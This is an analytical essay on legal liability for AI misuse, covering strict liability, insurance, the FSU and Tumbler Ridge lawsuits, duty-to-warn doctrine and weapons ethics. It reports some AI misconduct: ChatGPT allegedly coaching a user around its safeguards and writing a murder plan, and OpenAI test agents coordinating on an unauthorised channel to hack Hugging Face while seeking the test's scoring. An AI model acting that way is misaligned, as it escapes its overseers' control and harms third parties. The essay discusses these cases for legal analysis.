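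Ramakrishnan thinks Weil understates what negligence law can do. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury that nothing could have made its model safe would risk punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish.

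He is probably right about models that nobody should have released, but this does not help people hurt by a model whose release was reasonable. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, reports that judges and scholars have long explained strict liability as a backup for cases where an activity is reasonable but extraordinarily dangerous.

The legal category is abnormally dangerous activities. Under the current Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting is the standard case, because even a careful tunnelling company cannot be sure where all the debris will land. Storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals are other examples. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it does not qualify because nearly everyone does it.

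Misuse of AI fits this category badly, because the rule binds the company that blasts, not the one that sold it the dynamite. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself", which excludes danger that comes from improper use. On that reading, the thief who misuses the AI is the one carrying out the dangerous activity. Training a leading model is still uncommon because it takes so much computing, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the new hacking abilities of Anthropic's models within a year and a half.

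Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports using the doctrine but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for injuries and property damage. It would therefore cover a hospital's wrecked machines more easily than its stolen records. His leading example is a July 2026 test in which an OpenAI model, running with few safeguards, broke into several outside services. OpenAI ran the test itself and no customer misused the model, so OpenAI's position was much more like that of the company that blasts than that of the dynamite seller.

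A legislature could remove these obstacles. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would then pay without any proof of fault once the harm reached one of these levels:

- 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 people
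- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

A break-in at one hospital would probably not qualify, but a thousand break-ins in a year, costing a little over $1 million each, would. A developer that published open weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. The bill would impose nothing on ordinary users or on companies that only build products with a model, though other laws could still apply to them. Illinois SB 3444 would shield developers from negligence claims above almost the same thresholds for deaths and property damage.

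In summarising its case, the Future of Life Institute (2026) emphasises how hard it is for victims to prove carelessness inside a developer's laboratory. That difficulty is a good reason to relax the rules of proof, but courts could do so without abandoning negligence, for example by making the developer prove that it took care.

### A million licences

Suppose a company sells a million licences a year for a security tool, and each year there is a 1 in 10 chance that one buyer will use it to do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, or $100 a licence. Taking everything the attacker owns would cover about a cent of that $100.

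If buyers would pay $150 more, the company raises its price by $100 and keeps selling. If a safeguard costing $5 a licence would halve the risk, the company adds it without waiting for a court to rule that leaving it out is careless, because expected damages plus the safeguard come to $55 a licence instead of $100. In both cases, strict liability works as its supporters hope.

But if there is no such safeguard and buyers would pay only $60 more, the company cannot recover its $100, so it withdraws the tool. An English judge defended this result in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a road engine had burned a haystack. He wrote that if the owner's reward from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it causes, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

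The owner's reward, however, is only part of the tool's value. Suppose each licence also brings outsiders $60 of benefit, such as safer software at hospitals that never bought the tool. Each licence is then worth $120 and causes $100 of expected harm, so withdrawing the tool makes society $20 million a year worse off. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for foundation models because they have so many uses.

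Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits separately. In the example, a grant of $41 a licence would keep the tool on sale. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could work out the right grant for a technology with such varied and unpredictable uses, and that a general grant would not change how a model treats individual requests. However large its grant, a developer that must pay for any harm has a strong reason to make its model refuse a request for code that is probably innocent but could be used to harm somebody. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers, which sounds unworkable.

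This is the best argument against strict liability for AI, but a negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake, where a tool stays on sale despite doing more harm than good. If the outside benefit were only $30, the tool would be worth $90 a licence and do $100 of harm. A careful company would still sell it under a negligence rule, unless a court was willing to find the sale itself unreasonable. How often each mistake would happen depends on the size of the outside benefits, which have no good estimate for AI. Most of the outsiders who benefit are also not the people who get hurt, so a tool can be worth having overall and still ruin a hospital.

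### The coding tutor

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough from it to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He also imagines one that makes sending e-mail much more efficient, which helps a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay in both cases. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to apply it, and he seems right.

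Supporters can reply that they want a narrower rule. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to the emptied wallet, because the loss is too small. A law could also limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exclude tutoring and e-mail.

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define those capabilities clearly. He compares a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The hospital's engineer and the thief both used the second kind. The three models differ in how much serious harm each is likely to cause, which negligence law already weighs. A threshold based on the size of the loss is easier to apply, but it doesn't entirely exclude the tutor. If a former pupil blacks out a city, the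 loss may be large enough, and the tutor's developer has to argue instead that the lessons were too remote a cause.

He also argues that the appeal of strict liability largely disappears when there is a strong justification for releasing a dangerous model, for instance because it helps defenders more than attackers. This goes too far, because there is often a strong justification for blasting a tunnel, and the blasting company still has to pay for the neighbour's broken windows. A better way to distinguish the two cases is that the blasting company can include the cost of the windows in the price of the tunnel, which the public pays for and uses, while an AI developer cannot charge every hospital that its customers have made safer.

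### Losses larger than the company

On 11 September 2001, hijackers used Boeing aircraft to kill about 3,000 people. The hijackers could not have paid for the harm they caused, so the argument from judgment-proof attackers seems to imply that Boeing should pay. American road-safety officials use a figure of $12.5 million for the value of a life. At that rate, the deaths alone come to about $37.5 billion, roughly what all of Boeing was worth at the time.

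A defender of strict liability can accept that a sudden bill for the September 11 attacks would have ruined aircraft manufacturers, but only because nobody had planned for it. Airliners are worth far more to the world than the attacks cost, so manufacturers who had always known they would have to pay would have charged more for each aircraft and bought insurance.

This may answer the worry about bankruptcy, but it does not explain why Boeing in particular should pay. Airlines and airports decided who boarded, and the hijackers had also taken flying lessons, so their flight schools are in much the same position as the coding tutor. Making the richest company pay will often miss the one best placed to prevent the attack. Under negligence law, a court can ask whether Boeing should have built a stronger cockpit door without making it pay for the whole attack.

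Some losses would exceed any company's assets even with planning. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that owns $5 billion and risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe, with a 2% chance of catastrophe if it has no safety programme. The table shows the effects of three safety programmes under strict liability. The developer can never lose more than it owns, so its expected payout is far smaller than the expected harm to the public.

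| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m | $205m |

The public needs the comprehensive programme, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would work better, because a developer that spends more on safety improves its chance of owing nothing. On his figures, the advantage of negligence is limited. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, a developer that cares only about money will still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

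Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter losses on this scale. He would require developers to carry liability insurance and have courts award punitive damages after near misses. If a thief's program reached the controls of a hospital's ventilators but failed to stop them, the developer might have to pay for the deaths it had risked as well as the damage done. This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are a thousand near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, they probably can't deal with the worst risks. Courts would also need a credible way to estimate what might have happened, and with billions of dollars at stake, each side would hire experts to distort the estimate.

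Workers' compensation is a more modest model. In the nineteenth century, injured workers mostly bore their own losses. The law then made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault, with exceptions such as a worker's wilful misconduct, and accident rates fell as factories fitted guards to their machines. The payments follow a fixed scale, and workers generally cannot sue for more, so an insurer can predict what an injury will cost. A similar scale for AI would protect developers from enormous jury awards by limiting what they owe each victim. But their total liability would remain open-ended, because a developer cannot know how many people an attacker will hurt, while an employer knows how many workers it has.

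In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's total liability for an accident to the insurance available, but they warn that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects a cap for AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes, and a company has no financial reason to care about losses above the cap. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use different rules for different AI harms and consider the availability of insurance when deciding how much liability is reasonable.

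### Small planes, rental cars and vaccines

Both sides make predictions about what liability does to useful products. The evidence comes from other industries and is thin.

American makers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Over the same period, lawsuits against them multiplied, often over planes that were decades old. Marginal Revolution's *Why Don’t We Have Flying Cars?* (2024) blames a massive increase in liability but also cites growing federal regulation. We can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed to the decline.

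Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which freed makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents. The end of makers' liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the drop to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer count on suing the manufacturer.

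In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) similarly concluded, using data from every American state between 1970 and 1998, that car insurance makes drivers less careful and increases traffic deaths.

These are real drawbacks of protecting people from the consequences of their own accidents, but they have little bearing on misuse. A thief gets no compensation when the developer pays the hospital, so he has no reason to be less careful. The aviation study also tests liability to the wrong people. AVweb's *GARA* notes that the Act still lets anyone injured outside the aircraft sue. And because the Act covers planes that left the factory long ago, the study cannot show whether liability leads companies to design safer ones.

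Vehicle rental is a closer parallel. In 14 American jurisdictions, the owner of a rented vehicle used to be liable for the renter's careless driving, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. According to the trade magazine Auto Rental News, most capped the amount, but six, including New York, did not. The magazine reports that Budget had to pay millions after one of its renters seriously injured a pedestrian in New York City. It also reports that small rental companies in the state were closing because they could not get affordable insurance.

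The Graves Amendment abolished this liability nationwide on 10 August 2005 for claims based solely on the renter's negligence, as Lewis Brisbois' *Real Renter's Insurance* (2019) explains. A witness opposing it told the Senate Commerce Committee that the states had kept the old rule to give profitable companies a reason to promote safety, and that Congress had changed it without a committee hearing. Either account could be right. There appears to be no study of how the amendment affected prices, closures or accidents, although comparing the 14 jurisdictions with the rest of the country looks feasible. If the trade magazine is right about the small companies, strict liability may favour large firms that can absorb a bad year, and AI already has few leading developers.

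Vaccines resemble the licence example most closely, because a vaccinated child also protects other children whose parents paid nothing for the dose. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that shielding manufacturers from liability had "revitalized the vaccine marketplace", with more research, several new vaccines and partly stable prices. Her judgement describes what followed the change, but does not measure how much of the recovery the shield caused.

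Congress set up a fund that compensates children injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, paid for by a small tax on each dose. A similar fund for AI could compensate the second hospital without putting the whole loss on one developer. But it would be hard to finance with the same kind of tax, because the government can count the doses that vaccine makers sell, while anyone can copy open weights for free.

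## The view that an AI service is not a tool

The other four views all treat the AI developer as a supplier, and differ on what a supplier owes to the people its customers hurt. People who hold the fifth view do not regard a developer that runs its own model as a supplier. They compare a company that hosts a chatbot to a locksmith rather than to a shop that sells lockpicks. The shop does not know which doors a customer will open. A locksmith who comes out and opens a door for a customer does the work himself, and most people would expect him to ask for some sign that the customer lives there.

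Supporters point to three differences between a hosted model and a sold pistol:

- The model composes the advice that a particular user asks for, or carries out the act itself.
- The developer's system takes part in every use and can refuse.
- The developer may learn what a particular user intends.

How much these matter depends on the request. If the thief asks the flaw-finding model to check a program for flaws, his request looks the same as the hospital engineer's, so the developer learns nothing about him. If he then asks for code to break into the second hospital's network tonight and lock its records, his request reveals that he plans an attack.

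Courts have begun to hear arguments of this kind. By the start of September 2026, AI companies had faced more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Most concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. The suits over two shootings are the best test of the three differences, though much of what follows about ChatGPT's answers is allegation.

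### Florida State University

In April 2025 someone with a handgun killed two men and wounded six other people on the Florida State University campus. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty.

*Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman a time and place that would maximise the number of victims and advised him on the type of gun and ammunition. The authorities also say he learned from ChatGPT that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence and defective design, among other things. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued.

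Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation in April 2026. On 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of aiding and abetting mass shooters and of marketing a dangerous product as safe (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A criminal charge would be much harder to prove than the civil claims. Florida law treats a helper as guilty of the crime itself only if the helper intended the crime to happen, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the company intended it.

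OpenAI answers that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions", that anyone could have found the same facts in public sources, and that ChatGPT did not encourage anything illegal. Brown defends the company at more length in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*. Brown argues that people ask when a campus is busy for many reasons. They ask how guns work because they hunt or are curious, and researchers ask which shootings get press coverage. Ikner may also have asked these questions weeks apart, between chats about homework, exercise and hairstyling. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", but Brown doubts that it had all the relevant information at once.

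If Brown is right about the conversations, the first difference nearly disappears, because a system that reports when the student union is busy does what a map service does. The conversations the authorities describe are worse. "When is the union busiest?" and "When would I hit the most people?" may have the same answer, but only the second question reveals the user's purpose to the developer's system. The wording of the questions therefore matters more to this dispute than whether the answers were public.

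The public availability of the facts still helps OpenAI on causation. Joshi has to show that the gunman would have killed fewer people, or nobody, if ChatGPT had refused, and he could have learned when students eat lunch by standing outside and watching. A North Carolina suit is more favourable to the view. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The woman could not have found a plan fitted to her own marriage through a search engine.

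OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI therefore denies that the third difference applied to the gunman.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

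Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has also had to argue that the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, does not shield OpenAI. Since *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969), the guarantee has protected even people who advocate crime, unless they mean to bring about imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed.

Publishers of bad information also usually avoid liability. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked in reliance on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass, and they suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar. An AI service's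 answer about lunchtime crowds resembles the encyclopedia, while a working break-in program resembles the chart, or is even less like a book than the chart is.

The free-speech defence has failed at least once where the text was a set of instructions. Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed it murdered three people in Maryland. In *Rice v Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the families from suing for aiding and abetting. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no similar concession, so *Rice* shows only that the First Amendment does not automatically protect instructions.

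No employee of OpenAI writes ChatGPT's answers, so it is unclear whose speech they would be. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, was sued over a teenager's suicide. The judge rejected the company's free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. She was not prepared to call the output speech at that early stage, so the company could still raise the argument later. Character.AI settled in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

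A second defence, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects websites from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It matters legally here that a model composes its answers. A social network can point to the user who wrote a post, but OpenAI can hardly say that the user wrote ChatGPT's reply, though it could argue that the user's prompt and other people's texts supplied the substance. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that section 230 does not protect text an AI generates, but the Court has never decided the point. The two defences are also hard to combine, since a company that calls the answers its own expression has trouble calling them somebody else's information.

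### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed six more people, five of them children, at the local secondary school, and shot herself.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the suspect's account in June 2025, and that the company banned it without telling the police. She opened another account. Altman later published an apology to the town for the failure to report her.

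Families and survivors have filed dozens of suits in California, where OpenAI is based. They allege that the company's own safety team recommended sending the chats to the police and that its leaders vetoed the idea to protect the company's reputation. They also allege that one executive, Chris Lehane, controlled the decision, a claim OpenAI calls "absolutely false", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). British Columbia's government has also sued, repeating the allegation that leaders overruled staff, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports.

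The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of helping through ChatGPT's answers and of keeping quiet about what it knew. The law treats these two accusations very differently.

The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. ChatGPT also reportedly explained how to make a gun with a 3D printer. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on a court filing unsealed on 7 December, OpenAI counts more than 1,800 refusals to her requests and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI also says that she complained about a new version of ChatGPT in autumn 2025, said she would use other AI tools, and cut her use by over 90 percent.

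These figures make the aiding-and-abetting claim look weak, because a company whose system refused a customer 1,800 times does not seem to have adopted her crime as its own. But they also illustrate the second difference better than anything the plaintiffs have produced, since a pistol has no way to refuse its owner. If many of the 1,800 refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs will ask why OpenAI left that account open.

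To argue negligence, the families can borrow the reasoning in the Hyundai case. Two Ninth Circuit judges required no special relationship there because the cities were complaining about the makers' own designs, and ChatGPT's answers are likewise OpenAI's own doing. But the families would still have to show that the answers made a difference to an attack she carried out with guns.

OpenAI wants the whole dispute moved, arguing that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the cases depend on the province's policing, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, as Weichel (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In the main ruling so far, which concerned secrecy, Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the shooter's chats released in early December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's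 ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She does not appear to have decided whether OpenAI owed anybody a duty.

### The therapist's duty to warn

The second accusation, that OpenAI did not tell the police, is harder to turn into a legal claim. American law does not generally require people to report that somebody else is planning a crime. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, such as that between a therapist and a patient, but OpenAI denies that it has that kind of relationship with its users.

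That exception comes from a Californian case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take the matter further. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

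In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the victim or the police may be enough. The judges accepted that patients would lose some privacy, but wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." They did not extend the duty to the campus police, who had talked to the patient, Poddar, in person, because they had no special relationship with him or with his victim, Tarasoff.

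A chatbot developer has something in common with both a therapist and a gun seller. Many people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI's reviewers could read things that a gun seller would never hear. But a therapist examines a patient, usually more than once, and follows a profession's standards. A reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing a crime novel, and chat reviewers have no professional standards that a court could apply.

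California has also kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, because the threat did not point to an identifiable victim. A 1985 statute placed a similar limit on therapists' duty. The families' analogy is much stronger if Van Rootselaar's chats identified her school. If she described gun violence only in general terms, the analogy may fail even in California, where the duty originated. Joshi faces a harder case in Florida, where an appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991.

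### Lending to someone unfit

Negligent entrustment is the doctrine that covers lending a car or a gun to someone unfit to use it. It requires less of a company than a duty to warn does, because the company only has to stop supplying. The doctrine can apply even if the supplier didn't know of the danger, as long as it had reason to know. A few states extend it to gun sales.

In 2012 Janet Delana phoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it the same day. In *Delana v CED Sales* (2016), Missouri's supreme court let Delana sue the shop for negligent entrustment. Florida's supreme court had refused to apply the doctrine to car sales, but in *Kitchen v K-Mart* (1997) it held that a shop can be liable for selling a rifle to a buyer it knows or should know is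 drunk.

The doctrine fits hosting a model better than it fits selling a product. The developer supplies the model again with each answer, so the developer can act on what it has learned about the customer since the last one. Similarly, a rental company that learns on Tuesday that a customer drives drunk has no excuse for renting to him again on Wednesday.

But entrustment law offers little help to the Tumbler Ridge families. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account, it withdrew the access it had given her, which is all the law requires. The families would have to show that OpenAI had reason to know the second account was hers, and that the thing entrusted caused the harm. Van Rootselaar killed people with guns that OpenAI did not supply.

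The second hospital would have a stronger claim against a developer that kept serving an account after seeing it attack hospitals, because the harm would have come through the service the developer kept providing.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

A duty to report dangerous users would affect far more people than the few who turn out to be dangerous. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning a killing. An excellent detector that caught 45 of the 50 and wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000 would still flag about 50,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for every plotter it caught.

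Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false cases. If they dismissed 99 percent of them and kept all the real ones, the company would send the police 545 names, with about 11 innocent people for every real case. To do this, the reviewers would have to read the private conversations of 50,000 people.

Brown expects companies facing this kind of liability to go further and report anyone who asks about guns, mental health or historical violence. Officers would waste time on useless reports, and some encounters between armed police and frightened people would go badly. Users who wanted privacy would move to services abroad that ignore American police. Her prediction is plausible under a rule that punishes a company for every plotter it misses but never for reporting an innocent person. A rule that required only reasonable judgement would create less pressure to over-report, though a cautious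 company might still report too many people.

The objection is much weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, if the plaintiffs are right that a human team at OpenAI had already separated the shooter's account from the false alarms and recommended telling the police. A duty to act on such findings would produce far fewer reports than a duty to find every user planning an attack. But it would also give companies a reason not to look for these users, just as liability for known test results would give them a reason not to test.

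American privacy law poses little obstacle to a narrow duty. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies may disclose, but lets them tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI invoked the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, IT之家 reports. Congress has already created a narrow reporting duty that requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they discover, but not to search for them. A threat of violence is harder to recognise than an illegal image, so a similar law for threats would leave much more to the company's judgement.

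### A break-in with no burglar

OpenAI can blame a killer for each of the two shootings, but it has no such person to blame for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the platform while the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, reconstructed the episode in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. Around 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

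California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The toolmaker principle cannot help OpenAI here, because the principle holds the user responsible and OpenAI was the user. Ball's proposed immunity would not cover it either. The nearest precedent is *Dorset Yacht*, in which officers supervising young offenders went to bed and let them escape. California can make a similar complaint about how OpenAI supervised the agents, without settling whether an agent can be at fault.

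Since January 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred anyone who develops or uses an AI from defending a suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI might otherwise have argued that the agents acted on their own. Developers can still contest causation and argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

### Models as employees

Supporters of the view sometimes want to go beyond negligence and treat a model as an employee. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work and can organise it more safely, and that employees can rarely pay.

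The rule covers some very foolish behaviour. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the wall of the floating dry dock that held it, flooding the dock, which partly sank. This was not part of his duties, but the court made the government pay because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there. Someone could make a similar argument about Hugging Face, because agents that a company sets to work on hacking tests may well hack the wrong target.

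Ramakrishnan doubts, with good reason, that courts should extend the employer's rule to models. The rule makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so a court must first find that the employee committed one. A model is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. A judge could ask whether the model's conduct would have been wrongful in a human, but many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and it is unclear how a judge would decide that for 700 agents swapping messages. The employer's rule also imposes strict liability, so it would bring back the problem of the coding tutor, whose developer would be liable for lessons that anybody would call good. The duty of care that Ramakrishnan would impose on the release of agents uses the same comparison with human conduct, but liability would still depend on carelessness.

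The analogy may even help the developer in cases of misuse. When a firm lends a worker to another business, courts often ask who controlled the work, and may hold the borrower liable instead of the lender. The thief who rents the flaw-finding model chooses the target and gives the orders. A court that accepted the analogy could decide that the model was working for him, leaving the second hospital to seek damages from a thief who has no money.

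The employment analogy works better for a company that uses a model in its own business. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its website, so it did not need to rely on employment law.

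### Services that only return information

Defenders of developers reply that a service can take part in every use without owing anything to the people its users hurt. A phone company carries every word of a fraudster's call. The internet provider Cox won its case even though it kept connecting subscribers it knew had infringed copyright. Libraries, map services and search engines answer specific questions from individual people, including some criminals, and few people think librarians should ask why someone wants the information.

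The reply is strong for general information, but it doesn't protect every service that returns information. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online data broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. He waited for her outside the building and killed her. In *Remsburg v Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's supreme court held that an investigator who sells information about someone to a client must take reasonable care not to expose that person to an unreasonable risk, because stalking is a foreseeable result. Docusearch had looked up a fact about one woman at one man's request and sold it to him. A chatbot that finds a named person's workplace is in much the same position, while one that explains how stalkers find people is closer to the library.

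This suggests sorting AI services by what they do for the user. A model that summarises public facts has the best claim to be treated like a search engine. One that fits a plan to a named victim resembles Docusearch, and one that runs the break-in itself resembles the locksmith at the door. A single chatbot may do all of these in an hour, so a rule about "AI services" in general would be wrong much of the time. (How reliably a developer can refuse the dangerous requests and grant the rest is a separate, technical problem.)

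Open weights are a harder problem for the view. Once the thief has downloaded a model and runs it on his own computer, the developer takes no part in his requests, cannot refuse them and never learns what he intends. The only remaining difference from an ordinary tool is that the model composes the attack for him. The developer is more like someone who leaves a machine for opening any door out on the pavement, free for anyone to take, than like a locksmith. That may well be worse than what the locksmith does, but the objection is that the developer should have foreseen who would take the machine, which is an argument about careless supply.

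Heavy duties on hosted services alone could also send the worst users to models that nobody is monitoring. Van Rootselaar reportedly decided to use other AI tools after too many refusals, which shows how easily a determined user can leave. But a user who has to find and run an unguarded model alone may give up or get less help from it. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens.

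## How law and ethics treat things made for wrongdoing

Courts hesitate to blame suppliers of sugar, video recorders and internet connections for misuse because these products have so many honest uses. A company that sells microphones disguised as cocktail olives gets much less sympathy. The difference lies in the design, but philosophers and legislators disagree about what about the design matters.

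### What a rifle is for

Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47 assault rifle in 1946. Sixty years later he told a newspaper that he did not worry when people used it for national liberation or defence, but that it upset him to see it kill peaceful people. He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country. The philosopher John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), thinks a weapons designer cannot escape responsibility so easily.

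Forge starts from the principle that harming people without justification is wrong. He adds a "means principle", under which nobody may knowingly supply the means of doing harm unless the harm itself would be justified. This principle covers a weapons designer who might say that she only does calculations in a laboratory and never harms anyone. She can't plead ignorance, because "the whole point of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things". In his book *Designed to Kill*, Forge calls producing the means to harm others the "primary purpose" of weapons research.

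In the usual idea of dual use, which Forge has also examined, a technology has an acceptable intended use and a bad use that its developers did not intend. A car maker, for example, can truthfully say that cars are not meant to cause road deaths. A rifle fits this idea poorly because its designer meant it to be able to kill people. A soldier who repels an invader and a terrorist who attacks a market both use it to kill, and differ only in their causes.

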